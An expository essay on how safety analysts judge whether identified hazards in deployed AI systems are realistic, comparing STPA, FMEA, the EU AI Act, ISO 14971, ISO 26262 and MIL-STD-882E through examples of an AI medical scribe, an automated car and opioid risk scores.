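# Judging whether identified hazards are realistic in the safety analysis of deployed AI systems

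## What it means to call a hazard realistic

Hazard analysis is the part of safety engineering that looks for ways a system could do harm. Engineers developed its methods for military equipment, spacecraft, aircraft and nuclear plants, and researchers have since applied them to systems built on machine learning. A thorough search can find far more hazards than anyone has time to act on, so analysts have to judge which hazards are realistic, meaning that they could occur in the system as people actually use it. This judgement matters because a hazard that analysts reject will probably get no safeguard and no further attention.

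An AI scribe listens to a medical consultation and drafts the clinical note, which the clinician then corrects and signs. Suppose a patient mentions that penicillin once made her throat swell shut. The draft leaves this out, and the clinician, running late, signs it. Four months later, a doctor who has never met her reads the note, sees no allergy and prescribes amoxicillin, which is a penicillin, and the patient ends up in intensive care.

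Her injury is the *loss*, an outcome that stakeholders will not accept. Losses need not be physical, and a wrongful arrest or a leaked file would also count. The *hazard* is an earlier state of the system that can lead to a loss when combined with unfavourable conditions around it. Here, the hazard is a signed record that lacks an allergy the patient reported, which can injure her only if someone prescribes her a penicillin.

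Leveson and Thomas (2018), in their handbook on hazard analysis, distinguish hazards from their causes and from states the system must be in to do its job. A brake failure is a cause, and so is "the software mishears drug names". An aircraft has to fly to do its job, so being in flight is not a hazard, and neither is "the clinic relies on AI-drafted notes". Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define a hazard more broadly as any potential source of harm, which would include the mishearing. Two people who disagree about whether "the hazard" is realistic may therefore be judging different things.

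The *loss scenario* is the chain of steps by which the hazard arises and leads to the loss. For example, the patient mentions an allergy, the AI's draft note omits it, the clinician signs the note, and the next doctor prescribes a drug the patient is allergic to. Klang (2026) points out that people and software copy signed notes, summarise them and feed them to other AI tools, so a small omission can spread through a patient's record. A *mitigation* is a measure that stops the hazard from arising, as a prompt to confirm allergies before signing would, or limits the loss once the hazard has arisen, as a pharmacy check against a separately kept allergy list would.

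### Working forward and working backward

The allergy story is made up. It comes from looking at how a scribe works and reasoning forward to what could go wrong, which is *projective analysis* (also called prospective or proactive analysis). *Retrospective analysis* would instead begin with a patient who actually received the wrong antibiotic and trace the causes back through the prescription, the note and the draft. Leveson and Thomas describe System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for working forward and Causal Analysis based on Systems Theory (CAST) for working backward from an accident. Both methods use the same model of accidents, in which losses can come from unsafe interactions between parts that all worked as specified.

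Before launch, analysts have only the design and what they know of similar systems. Once people use the system, analysts also have a record of its use. That record matters because, according to the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), safety considerations are not always apparent until a system operates in the real world.

However, the record is also incomplete. *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (Dai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studied the comments that doctors in a large US hospital system submitted about an AI scribe's notes. Of 470 doctors, 415 submitted none. The researchers warn against taking this as a sign of satisfaction, since a doctor may correct an error without reporting it. Retrospective analysis can only start from problems that someone noticed and reported, while a projective list includes hazards that nobody has encountered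 yet, some of which will never occur.

### Where the judgement falls in STPA, FMEA and HAZOP

Analysts who use STPA look for hazards by asking how each control action in a system could be unsafe. A control action is a command or decision by which one part of the system steers another, and signing a note is one. Leveson and Thomas set out four steps, which would go roughly like this for the scribe:

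1. **Define the purpose.** Stakeholders name the losses. Analysts draw a boundary around the part of the world that designers and operators can influence, and write down the hazards, each tied to its losses.
2. **Draw the control structure.** This is a diagram of who or what controls what, and what feedback comes back. The clinician controls the record by signing; her feedback is the draft on the screen and her memory of the visit.
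3. **Identify unsafe control actions.** An *unsafe control action* is a command or decision that, given, withheld or mistimed in some context, leads to a hazard. Analysts check four cases for every action: someone fails to give it, gives it, gives it at the wrong moment or in the wrong order, or stops it too soon or keeps it up too long. One entry would read "the clinician signs the note when it omits an allergy the patient stated".
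4. **Write the loss scenarios.** Analysts explain why anyone would do that. Perhaps a blank allergy line looks the same as "none known", and the clinician believes the draft is complete. They also ask how a correct action could come to nothing, for instance if she adds the allergy and the record system fails to save her edit.

None of these steps requires anyone to rate how likely a scenario is. Leveson and Thomas call STPA a worst-case method, and they keep an unsafe control action on the list even where a safeguard exists, because the safeguard may fail. Under that rule, a clinic could not remove the missing allergy from the list on the grounds that clinicians read every note.

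Analysts still make judgements about realism. Some are recorded, as when an analyst marks one of the four cases "not applicable", and the handbook tells reviewers to verify those entries. The analyst also decides, without recording the judgement, how bad the "worst case" may be, where to stop adding causes in the fourth step, and what goes into the diagram. Several of the handbook's own lists of causes for aircraft braking trouble end in "Etc." If the diagram leaves out the tool that summarises old notes for the next doctor, the spread that Klang describes will never come up.

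In Failure Mode and Effects Analysis (FMEA), a team breaks a process into steps or a device into components and lists the ways each can fail. For each failure mode, the team records the effect, the probable cause and any existing safeguards. It then scores the modes, commonly for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, and works down from the highest score. For the scribe, "draft omits allergy" would be a failure mode of the drafting step. Leveson and Thomas object that FMEA treats accidents as the result of component failures whose probabilities analysts can estimate one by one, an assumption that is less suited to software or people than to mechanical parts such as valves.

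In FMEA, a team judges realism explicitly when it gives a failure mode a frequency score, but a very low score can mean "rare" or "impossible here", and a reader of the table cannot tell which. The team also judges realism implicitly at an earlier stage, when it chooses which failure modes to include in the table, and a mode dismissed then never gets a score. In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a team applies guide words such as "no", "more" and "late" to the design to identify possible departures from the intended behaviour. It judges realism on the spot by deciding whether each departure has a believable cause.

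### Four questions that pass for one

"Is that realistic?" can mean at least four things, and the evidence that answers one of them often has no bearing on the next.

One case anywhere is enough to show that a hazard can happen. For the hazard of an AI scribe leaving out an allergy, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, ran 142 consultations through three commercial scribes and found that the verified failures were concentrated in a few areas, including allergy and medication information. Jinoos Yazdany, a rheumatologist who directs AI monitoring at the University of California, San Francisco, has presented a case from practice in which she and a patient decided to stop tacrolimus because of serious side effects, but the scribe wrote "Continue tacrolimus". That error is a wrong instruction rather than a missing allergy, so it is evidence for a closely related hazard.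 Showing that a hazard cannot happen is much harder, since a lack of recorded cases may only mean that nobody looked.

Whether a hazard can occur in a particular clinic depends on how the clinic has set up its software, and a change of settings can reverse the answer. Fox and colleagues gave none of the scribes a patient record, while integrated deployments often fill in some details from one. They name patient identities and dates as details that a record would have supplied. Allergies might work the same way. If a clinic's software copies known allergies into every note, a known allergy can appear there even if the scribe omits it from the draft. An allergy that the patient mentions for the first time can still go missing.

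Both report counts and calculated frequencies can mislead about how often a hazard occurs. Wrong medication names, doses and instructions made up the largest group of safety comments that Dai and colleagues found, but they treat the comments as signs that problems exist and make no claim about the absolute level of risk. The second-largest group concerned sleep medicine and appears to reflect one specialist who submitted many comments. Leveson and Thomas describe an aviation case, with no AI involved, in which the maker of a lithium-ion battery expected its cells to vent once in 10 million flight hours, but two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013.

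*How bad would it be?* Healthcare Dive, a trade publication, gives the example of an AI scribe that omits a drug the patient already takes, which could expose the patient to a harmful interaction. A missing allergy could lead to anything from a rash to a death. People will agree that the death is unacceptable, but they agree less about other harms from AI. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024), which applied STPA to three AI systems, describes this as a difference from the method's traditional uses. Everyone thinks a plane that could crash is unsafe, but there is no comparable consensus on which outcomes of an AI system are unacceptable. Stakeholders could well differ, for example, over a note that misgenders a patient, one of the complaints in the survey that Dai and colleagues analysed.

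Two analysts at the same clinic might answer like this:

| Question about the missing allergy | First analyst | Second analyst |
|---|---|---|
| Can it happen at all? | Yes | Yes |
| Can it happen in this clinic? | Yes, clinicians sign in a hurry | No, clinicians check every draft before signing |
| How often? | Perhaps once a month | Never |
| How bad would it be? | It could kill someone | It could kill someone |

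The two analysts would flatly disagree if asked only whether the hazard is realistic, but they actually differ over what clinicians do in the minute before they sign, which someone could find out. Both positions have real counterparts. In *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, a study of one medical group, clinicians considered their scribe safe as long as they examined each note before submitting it. HealthDay's *Trump And Kennedy Seek To Relax Safeguards For AI Healthcare Tools* (2026) reports safety researchers' worry that clinicians might not be diligent about catching errors. The second analyst's case is weaker than it looks because it needs every clinician to check every draft properly. "Rarely" would be easier to defend than "never", and would put the dispute under the third question.

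Strictly speaking, the realism judgement is the answer to the second question. Frequency and severity belong to *risk*, which Feakins and colleagues define as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. In practice, the two judgements are not always kept separate. The National Academies list eight basic steps in a functional safety assessment. The first is to identify hazards and the second is to evaluate their likelihood and consequences, but no step is specifically for asking whether a hazard can arise in the deployment at hand. The field also has no agreed term for that judgement. Engineers, regulators and lawyers speak of credible, plausible or reasonably foreseeable hazards, and some laws and technical standards set their own tests for these terms.

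### Two ways of being wrong

A *false dismissal* is the rejection of a hazard that can occur. It can lead to a loss, and the error tends to be discovered late because people rarely monitor for a hazard they have ruled out. The Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft with no AI on board, is a possible example. The sensors on its landing legs gave false signals when the legs unfolded, and the software took these for touchdown and shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface. According to Leveson and Thomas, the engineers knew that the sensors behaved this way, but the software requirements did not mention it. They suggest that this was perhaps because the software was not supposed to be running when the legs unfolded. Software engineers later decided to start it early to even out the load on the processor. If that explanation is right, the dismissal was sound for the original design but became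 wrong when the software's start time changed.

Analysts of a deployed system also work under pressure to dismiss hazards, because every flaw they find comes to light late, when the system is already in use. Leveson and Thomas write that when safety flaws are found too late to fix, effort shifts to finding "arguments that the identified flaws do not need to be fixed".

A *false retention* keeps a hazard that cannot occur. It does not injure patients directly, but it can cause small harms that add up. For example, a clinic might add a confirmation screen for an omission that its software already prevents. Doctors would then have to click through the screen at every visit, probably paying less attention each week. False retentions also lengthen the hazard list. Leveson and Thomas advise against listing more than about seven to ten system-level hazards, because a longer list is hard to review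 and makes missing hazards harder to notice. They recommend grouping hazards under broader headings, which shortens the list without rejecting any of them.

A stricter standard of proof keeps fewer false hazards but dismisses more real ones, sometimes many more. Fox and colleagues had AI models review candidate errors in the scribes' notes. These were errors in finished notes rather than hazards, but the reviewers likewise had to decide which candidates to keep and which to reject. With the same model and evidence, a strict instruction to refute whatever was defensibly refutable led reviewers to keep 9.3% of the candidates, while a lenient instruction led them to keep 79.0%. A physician co-author then examined nine candidates that the strict panel had rated important but rejected, and judged all nine to be genuine failures. Nine cases selected this way do not give an overall rate of false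 dismissal. However, the panel's recorded reasons for rejection included documentation convention and immateriality, neither of which means that the note was right. The same thing can happen in a hazard log, the maintained record of hazards and the decisions on them, if analysts write "unrealistic" against a hazard when they mean that it is too minor to address.

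## The test a hazard must pass before it counts

A law or technical standard often determines what analysts must count as a "realistic" hazard. Under some tests, a hazard counts if a competent company could have foreseen it. Other tests depend on how often the harm, or the situation in which it could happen, occurs. A rare but obvious hazard can therefore count under one standard and be excluded under another.

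### "Reasonably foreseeable" in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act puts detailed safety duties on *high-risk* systems. These include AI for certain listed purposes, such as biometric identification, and AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices. The *provider*, roughly the company that develops a system or sells it under its own name, must manage its risks for as long as the system exists. The European Commission's *Article 9*, an online edition of the law as amended to July 2026, lists four steps:

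1. Identify and analyse "the known and the reasonably foreseeable risks" to health, safety or fundamental rights when people use the system as intended.
2. Estimate and evaluate the risks that may emerge in intended use and under "reasonably foreseeable misuse".
3. Evaluate other risks that may arise, using data gathered once the system is on the market.
4. Adopt targeted measures against the risks identified in step 1.

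None of the steps sets a minimum probability. The European Commission's *Article 3* includes probability in the Act's definition of risk, so probability does matter later, when the provider judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Whether a provider may leave a very rare risk out of step 1 depends on the meaning of "reasonably", which the Act does not define.

The EU AI Act's definition of "reasonably foreseeable misuse" also leaves unclear what counts as reasonably foreseeable. It covers use outside the intended purpose that "may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour" or from interaction with other systems, which repeats the phrase without explaining it. White & Case's *EU AI Act Handbook* (2025), a law firm's guide, lists the term among core concepts that the Act either leaves undefined or defines in a way that raises as many questions as it answers.

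Even so, some cases depend on the wording. Suppose the maker of a high-risk AI scribe tells clinicians to read every draft before signing. A clinician who signs without reading departs from the instructions, but this is predictable in a busy clinic, so the maker cannot dismiss the missing allergy by saying that clinicians are supposed to check.

Article 9 also excludes risks, even realistic ones, that the provider could not reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. If a clinic has so few staff that nobody has time to read drafts, the provider can redesign the signing screen or issue a warning, but it cannot hire doctors for the clinic. An analyst who leaves the staffing problem out of the provider's analysis should write "outside the provider's control" in the hazard log rather than "unrealistic", which would be false and could mislead the clinic.

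### When the duties start, and how data from use enters

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for systems with a listed high-risk purpose and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Most systems already on the market by the relevant date are covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. A private company could therefore keep using an older high-risk system for years without Article 9 ever applying to that system.

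Where Article 9 applies, the analysis must continue after launch. The data for step 3 come from a monitoring system that the provider must run under the European Commission's *Article 72*. The provider must "actively and systematically" collect and analyse data on the AI system's performance throughout its lifetime, from the organisations that use it or from other sources. Where relevant, the provider must also examine how the system interacts with other AI systems, which for a scribe could include a tool that summarises old notes. The Commission must publish guidance and a template for the monitoring plan by 2 September 2027, three months before the first high-risk duties begin.

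Step 4 oddly calls for measures against the risks identified in step 1 without mentioning risks that turn up in the data. However, the provider must repeat the whole process regularly, so a risk found in the data this year is a *known* risk at the next review. It then enters step 1 and calls for measures. If a hospital's audit finds a dozen notes with missing allergies, the scribe's maker can no longer rely on an earlier judgement that this would not happen.

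When the police are the users, the monitoring duty does not cover their sensitive operational data. So the maker of a face recognition system might never see the records that connect a false match to a wrongful arrest.

### Medical devices and health software

Makers of medical devices have worked with foreseeability for much longer. Their international standard for risk management, ISO 14971, covers software that is itself a medical device. ISO confirmed the current edition (ISO, 2019) in 2025. According to *ISO 14971:2019 & TR 24971 Explained*, a guide from the software vendor Greenlight Guru, manufacturers must identify known and foreseeable hazards in both normal and fault conditions. The guide adds that FMEA alone is not enough, because it deals only with single faults. That matters for AI because a scribe can omit an allergy while every component is running normally.

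ISO 14971 uses "hazard" as broadly as Feakins and colleagues do, and it defines a *hazardous situation* as a circumstance in which people, property or the environment are exposed to a hazard. STPA analysts use "hazard" to mean something closer to a hazardous situation. A scribe's tendency to drop details would be a hazard in ISO's sense, and a patient would be in a hazardous situation when their doctor prescribes from an incomplete note. Judging whether a hazard is realistic mostly means judging the situation, because nearly any device has some potential source of harm.

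The standard's definition of reasonably foreseeable misuse, which the consultancy Johner Institute quotes, refers to "readily predictable human behaviour". This seems slightly narrower than the AI Act's definition, although a clinician signing in a hurry would fit both. Johner Institute contrasts foreseeable misuse with *abnormal use*, such as a hospital technician disabling a ventilator's alarms to prevent distraction. The boundary is debatable, because alarms that sound too often make that behaviour fairly predictable too.

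ISO 14971 does not set acceptable risk levels and requires manufacturers to set their own criteria, so two companies can estimate the same risk from the same hazard and decide differently about it. The accompanying guidance from ISO (2020) has a separate clause on risks whose probability cannot be estimated, so the lack of an estimate is no reason to drop a hazard.

In England, makers of health software also follow DCB0129, a clinical risk standard with much the same structure. They enter known and foreseeable hazards to patients in a hazard log, then rate each one for severity and likelihood and record the ratings there. A hazard's likelihood affects how much the maker must do about it.

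### Exposure classes and probability levels

ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, explicitly lets analysts exclude very unlikely situations. Analysts pair each hazard with a driving situation and rate how severe the injuries could be, how often vehicles are in that situation (*exposure*), and whether the driver or others could still avoid the harm (*controllability*). The exposure classes are E0 ("incredible"), E1 (very low), E2 (low), E3 (medium) and E4 (high). Analysts can drop a situation in class E0 if they record why, and the hazard then needs no safety integrity level for that situation.

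An exposure class describes the surroundings, so assigning one doesn't require an estimate of how often the software will fail. This suits software because its failures are systematic rather than random. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) cites the standard's account of systematic software failures, which have a definite cause that only a change to the design or a similar factor can remove.

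The US military's system safety standard, MIL-STD-882E, works with the probability of the harm itself. It has five probability levels and a sixth entry, "Eliminated". Analysts combine the level with a severity category to find the risk in this matrix, which Leveson, in *Improving the Standard Risk Matrix using STPA* (2019), reproduces:

| Probability | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
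|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

A catastrophic hazard is still rated Medium when analysts consider it improbable. They remove it from the matrix only once someone has eliminated it, so hazards they don't expect are recorded separately from hazards that cannot happen. An FMEA frequency score may not distinguish the two.

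Khlaaf recommends basing AI risk assessment on this standard rather than on hardware methods such as FMEA. Her example is a language model whose output encodes bias that harms some groups more than others. She rates the severity as critical and the likelihood as occasional, with a probability between one in 1,000 and one in ten. How alarming that is depends heavily on what the probability is measured over. If it covers a machine's whole life, most machines would never cause the harm. If it applies to each conversation, a service that handles 100,000 conversations a day would have 100 harmful ones a day even at the lowest probability in the range.

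### One pedestrian, three tests

A person steps into the road where there is no marked crossing. A car controlled by an automated driving system is heading towards her, and the system will not brake or steer away. That state is the hazard, and her death would be the loss.

Article 9 does not apply directly to cars. The amended scope rule, reprinted in *AI Act Documents*, applies only a few of the Act's provisions to the product group that includes cars. The European Commission's *Article 109* requires officials who write vehicle rules for AI safety components to take the high-risk requirements "into account". Applying Article 9's wording to the pedestrian example still shows how it differs from the engineering tests.

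The hazard easily passes the test. People cross roads wherever it suits them, and a company that builds a car for city streets should know this. The hazard arises in intended use of the AI system. Her crossing is not "misuse", because she is not using the system. How often the hazard occurs doesn't matter at this stage.

Under ISO 26262, whether the hazard counts depends on where the car drives. Exposure is high in a city, so the hazard counts there and probably leads to strict safety requirements. Exposure would be far lower on a fenced motorway, but a rating of E0 would still be hard to defend, since drivers of broken-down cars do walk on motorways. ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions, but the system might work as designed and still be unsafe because its designers didn't account for people away from crossings. In that case the hazard belongs under a companion standard, ISO 21448, which covers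 shortcomings in the intended function. A team that used only ISO 26262 could therefore leave the hazard out without having judged it unrealistic.

An analyst could apply the scale in MIL-STD-882E, a military standard, to the same car. Suppose each car has one chance in 10,000 of killing someone in this way during its working life. "Remote" would be a fair label for one car, and with a catastrophic severity the risk would be Serious. A fleet of 20,000 such cars would be expected to kill two people. "Remote" then looks wrong for the fleet, and the risk rises to High, but the hazard stays on the list in both cases.

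| Test | What decides the verdict | City streets | Fenced motorway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 9 wording | What the provider had reason to know | Counts | Counts |
| ISO 26262 | How often cars meet the situation | Counts, if a malfunction causes it | Counts at low exposure; drops out if the analyst justifies E0 |
| MIL-STD-882E | Probability of the death, per car or per fleet | Counts, at Serious or High | Counts, at Medium or above |

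### The dispute over screening by likelihood

An analyst using STPA would assume the worst conditions, such as a pedestrian standing in a dark road and looking the other way, without asking how often people cross there. Leveson, who developed STPA, defends this choice by arguing that nobody can soundly estimate likelihood for modern systems.

Leveson argues that past failure rates come from past systems, while new ones contain more software and new technology. People also change how they use a system even when its design stays the same. She says software-related accidents almost always come from flawed requirements, and backup hardware and careful programming do not fix a missing requirement. Official assessments also tend to assume that operators will notice a problem and respond correctly, although investigators often blame operators after accidents. People who cannot easily think of a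 cause for an event tend to treat it as impossible.

Leveson's evidence comes from two defence projects, neither of which involved AI. In the official risk assessment for an upgraded Black Hawk helicopter, analysts rated the loss of displayed flight information as catastrophic but improbable. They considered only two safeguards, duplicate hardware and rigorous software development. When Leveson and her colleagues applied STPA, they found what she calls "realistic and relatively likely scenarios" for all the specific failures the assessment had dismissed as improbable. The second project was a naval vessel with software-controlled positioning. Its owners put it into service relying on the official assessment, and within two months it collided with a nuclear submarine. Leveson writes that the accident sounds like a scenario STPA had identified.

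This is weak support for a general claim. Leveson calls the evidence anecdotal, she was comparing her own method with a rival, and she gives no count of STPA scenarios that never happened. Calling a scenario "relatively likely" is also a likelihood judgement of the kind she distrusts.

An event with several possible causes is at least as probable as its most likely cause. This follows from the rules of probability, and the Black Hawk case illustrates it. Suppose a display has one chance in a million of going blank through a hardware fault and one in 1,000 through a flawed software requirement. Analysts who consider only the hardware will underestimate the probability by a factor of about 1,000. Leaving out causes can only make an estimate too low, and analysts most often leave out flawed requirements and human error.

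The practical reply to Leveson is that nobody can work through an unscreened list. A diagram with ten control actions gives 40 cases to check under STPA's four headings. If half of these are unsafe in some context and each has five plausible explanations, the team has 100 loss scenarios for one small system. Leveson concedes a version of this problem when she writes that assessing every combination of component failures is usually infeasible. Khlaaf describes a similar problem in AI, where general-purpose models have so many possible applications that assessing their risks becomes intractable. A team that does not screen openly will still run out of time, and it will add safeguards for whichever scenarios it happened to write down first.

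So the reply shows that analysts need some way to set priorities, but that need does not make a bad estimate more accurate. There are also other ways to shorten the work, such as Khlaaf's proposal to limit the analysis to the system's *operational design domain*, the conditions in which it is meant to work. This makes the task manageable without estimating any probabilities, provided that operators keep the system within those conditions.

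Leveson's own proposal is to replace likelihood with the strength of the available controls. Her example ranking, applied here to the missing allergy, starts with the strongest:

1. **Design can eliminate the cause.** The scribe never writes the allergy line, and the record fills it from a separately kept list.
2. **Design can reduce or control it.** The clinician has to confirm the allergies before the software accepts a signature.
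3. **Someone or something can detect it and limit the harm.** A pharmacy check catches the prescription.
4. **Only training and procedures are available.** A policy tells clinicians to read every draft.

The analyst who ruled out the missing allergy because clinicians check every draft was relying on a control from the bottom of this ranking. *A System-Theoretic Approach to Risk Analysis* (Gregorian and Yoo, 2021), a thesis that Leveson supervised, turns the idea into an alternative to the MIL-STD-882E matrix that replaces probability with the effectiveness of mitigations.

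This substitution can mislead because the strength of a control indicates how well people could deal with a hazard, not how often the hazard would arise without it. A hazard with only weak controls could be rare. Leveson acknowledges that she is assuming a link between controls and likelihood, and argues that this is better than inventing probabilities or leaving out everything except hardware. For a deployed system, the approach has the clear advantage that someone can check whether the confirmation screen exists and whether clinicians click straight through it.

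Her objections are weakest against exposure. Researchers can count how often people cross a given road away from a crossing without having to predict what the software will do. The count can go out of date, for instance if a school opens nearby, but researchers can correct it by counting again. Exposure data are least helpful at the bottom of the scale, where an analyst wants to declare a situation incredible but has hardly any observations.

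On this evidence, it is safer to use likelihood to rank hazards than to delete them. Ranking a hazard too low delays a safeguard, but wrongly deleting it can prevent anyone from ever considering one. The difference shrinks if a team never reaches the bottom of its list, so hazards there need a review date. Teams that multiply likelihood into a risk priority number have the same problem, because an unsound estimate makes the number unsound too.

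### What the analyst had reason to know

A foreseeability test uses no numbers, but its result depends heavily on when it is applied. A hazard is reasonably foreseeable if a competent company in the same position would have known about it, whether or not the actual company's analysts thought of it. That knowledge includes the complaints the company has received, its test results and what others have published, so each published incident adds to the hazards a company has reason to foresee.

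For example, the EU's 2026 amendments ban certain AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent, starting on 2 December 2026. The ban can cover a system even if its provider never intended such images, if they are a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome and the system lacks adequate safeguards. According to the preamble, safeguards should take account of "known and reasonably foreseeable misuse", including ways around them that need no significant technical modification. Providers must also correct misuse that people observe or report. Once users have described a wording that gets past a filter, a provider will struggle to argue that it was unforeseeable.

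The same reasoning applies to the earlier examples. After an Uber test vehicle killed a woman crossing a road outside a crosswalk in 2018, no developer of driving systems could plausibly call that situation unforeseeable. Now that Fox and colleagues have reported allergy and medication errors in three commercial scribes, the maker of a fourth has reason to expect similar errors. It could argue that its product is different, perhaps because a separate program captures every allergy the patient mentions, but it would need to show that the program works.

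Once a type of accident has happened, it usually remains foreseeable, although a redesign may make a repeat impossible. Its probability rating can rise or fall, and a long period without accidents pushes it down. In 1994, American fighter pilots mistakenly shot down Black Hawk helicopters, an accident that Leveson attributes partly to lost communication between the helicopter crew, air controllers and fighter pilots. The official 2012 assessment of the upgraded Black Hawk still rated communication losses as relatively unlikely and left out that combination of conditions. An analyst could try to defend the rating by pointing to the years without a repeat, but nobody could claim that the combination was unforeseeable.

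A test based on knowledge could give companies a reason not to look for hazards. The word "reasonably" reduces that incentive, because a company cannot plead ignorance of something a competent competitor would have known. Duties to gather data reduce it further. Article 72 requires active collection, and Greenlight Guru notes that device makers under ISO 14971 "can't simply wait for complaints". Neither duty helps with incidents that other companies keep to themselves, so which hazards the test covers depends on how much an industry publishes.

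Analysts who dismiss a hazard as "not foreseeable" should record the date and the incident sources they searched. Otherwise, a later reviewer cannot tell whether the judgement was wrong from the start or whether a newer incident has since disproved it.

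## Writing a hazard as a chain of steps that can be checked

None of these tests works on a hazard as vague as "the model may be biased", which leaves open whom the bias affects, which output it distorts and how people use that output. Nearly every model is biased in some way, so nobody could find evidence against the claim, and a team that accepts it still doesn't know what to fix.

Careful analysts write such entries too. Jatho, Mailloux and colleagues (2023), in *Concrete Safety for ML Problems*, applied STPA to the scores that US doctors and pharmacists use to judge whether a patient might misuse drugs such as opioid painkillers. One of their 11 hazards is simply "Problematic/Biased Data". Their longer notes on losses mention something more specific, which is that poor people may get higher scores because method of payment is a factor. An analyst could write this as a chain:

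1. An uninsured patient pays cash for her painkillers.
2. The software treats cash payment as a sign of risk and gives her a higher score than an insured patient with the same history.
3. A pharmacist sees the score and refuses to fill her next prescription.
4. She goes without the drug and is left in severe pain.

Anyone with the right document can check the second step. In *Algorithmic opacity in opioid risk scoring*, Wang, Stofer and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the most widely used score, NarxCare, from technical documentation that its maker released in 2023. The published inputs they describe are opioid doses and the numbers of prescriptions, prescribers and pharmacies. The researchers added payment type themselves. This is evidence against the second step, but it isn't conclusive, because they also say NarxCare may use undisclosed inputs. A reviewer who had only the words "biased data"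 would not have known what to look for in the documentation.

### The procedure

STPA supplies the first half of the procedure. According to Rismani and colleagues, a full description of an unsafe control action has five parts: the controller, the action, the way it goes wrong (for example, by coming too late), the context and the hazard it leads to. Adding the loss at the end and two questions about evidence gives these steps:

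1. Name the actor, meaning the person, organisation or piece of software that does something. "The system" is usually too broad.
2. Name the action, which can be a failure to act.
3. Give the context that makes the action unsafe. A pharmacist should refuse a forged prescription, but not a valid one for a patient in severe pain.
4. Describe the resulting state. This is the hazard.
5. Name the loss and who suffers it.
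6. For each link in the chain, write down what would have to be true.
7. For each link, write down what evidence could show it.

Analysts should finish writing the last step of the chain before they search for evidence. Otherwise they may accept whatever they find, for example by treating a figure on the software's accuracy as proof of what pharmacists do.

A chain can have any number of links, but Jatho and colleagues advise going only as deep as the team needs to work out how to control the hazard. To make the chain easier to check, the team should also split any link whose parts need different evidence. For example, "The pharmacist sees a wrong score and refuses" should be two links, because the team can use data on patients to show that the score was wrong but needs data on pharmacists to show why they refused.

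All the steps must be able to happen to the same patient. Suppose the software gives wrong high scores mostly to cancer patients, and doctors ignore the score when a patient has cancer. Wrong scores and refusals could both be common, but the full chain would rarely or never occur.

Disproving one step rules out only that chain. If payment method turns out not to affect the score, a patient could still get a wrongly high score because her doctor retired and she had to find a new one. To dismiss the hazard, analysts would have to disprove a step in every chain they can find that leads to it. That takes longer now that a language model can write dozens of believable chains in minutes.

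### The study of prescription-drug risk scores

US states track prescriptions for controlled drugs in databases called Prescription Drug Monitoring Programs. Many states have added a machine-learning score that estimates a patient's risk. In an informal search, Jatho and colleagues confirmed that 27 of 51 jurisdictions (the states and the District of Columbia) used such a score.

Their team had five machine-learning researchers, a sociologist and an STPA expert. They had no access to the live scoring system or its data, so they worked from operating manuals, descriptions of pharmacy workflows, state rules and other legal references, training documents, and studies in which researchers had rebuilt similar models from similar data.

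These sources give good information about what the software is for and what clinicians are told to do with it, but little about what clinicians actually do. The team had no doctor, pharmacist or patient who could have filled that gap. Jatho and colleagues consider the team adequate, but add that an STPA depends on its experts much more than a conventional safety analysis does. Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond the ML Model*, also had little information about the text-to-image models they studied, but they held workshops with 15 artists who used such tools and interviewed eight people who built, evaluated or managed them. Interviews with a few pharmacists would have helped the clinical software analysis in the same way.

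The analysis of the scores began with about 30 possible losses, which the team reduced to five groups. They then examined two of the seven main control loops and found 13 unsafe control actions. The table entry for a risk score that is too high lists six hazards by number, including under-prescribing, abandonment (a doctor dropping a patient) and "patient gives up on medical system". It does not include who acts on the score or in what circumstances.

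Several of these hazards are really successive links in one chain. A wrong score comes first, then a refusal, and then a patient who stops seeking care. The hazard itself is that a patient who needs a drug cannot get it because someone trusted a wrong score. Written out with the two questions, the chain looks like this:

| Link | What would have to be true | What could show it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A low-risk patient gets a high score | Some high scorers never develop an opioid problem | Following scored patients over time |
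| 2. A doctor or pharmacist sees the score | Software or rules put it in front of them | Manuals, state rules, access logs |
| 3. They refuse treatment because of it | They would have treated the same patient if the score had been lower | A trial, or a comparison of similar patients with different scores |
| 4. The patient goes without effective treatment | Nobody else provides it | Later prescriptions, interviews with patients |
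| 5. The patient suffers a loss | Lack of treatment causes pain, lost work, or an overdose on illegal drugs | Health, work and death records of refused patients |

The second link is the easiest to support. Jatho and colleagues report that most state programmes require clinicians to score patients when they write or fill certain prescriptions, and that five of the seven largest US pharmacy businesses require their pharmacists to use a score. At least some pharmacists very likely read the score, though others may barely glance at it.

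### Whether the score flags the wrong patients

Jatho and colleagues take their error rates from the economist Angela Kilby, who tested models built on similar data. Among the 1% of patients with the highest scores, 11% were true positives. These true positives made up 37% of all the patients the score should have found.

In a hypothetical population of 100,000, the score flags the top 1%, or 1,000 people. Of these, 110 are true cases and 890 are not. If those 110 are 37% of all true cases, there are about 297 true cases in total, so the score misses about 187.

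A better model would not remove most of the wrong flags, because there are only 297 true cases, and any model that flags 1,000 people must be wrong about at least 703 of them. Kilby, in Northeastern University's *Say Hello to Your Addiction Risk Score*, compares the task to finding "a needle in a haystack". The score is informative, since a flagged patient is about 37 times as likely as the average patient to be a true case (11% against 0.3%). However, a clinician who treats every flag as a finding of addiction would be wrong about eight times in nine.

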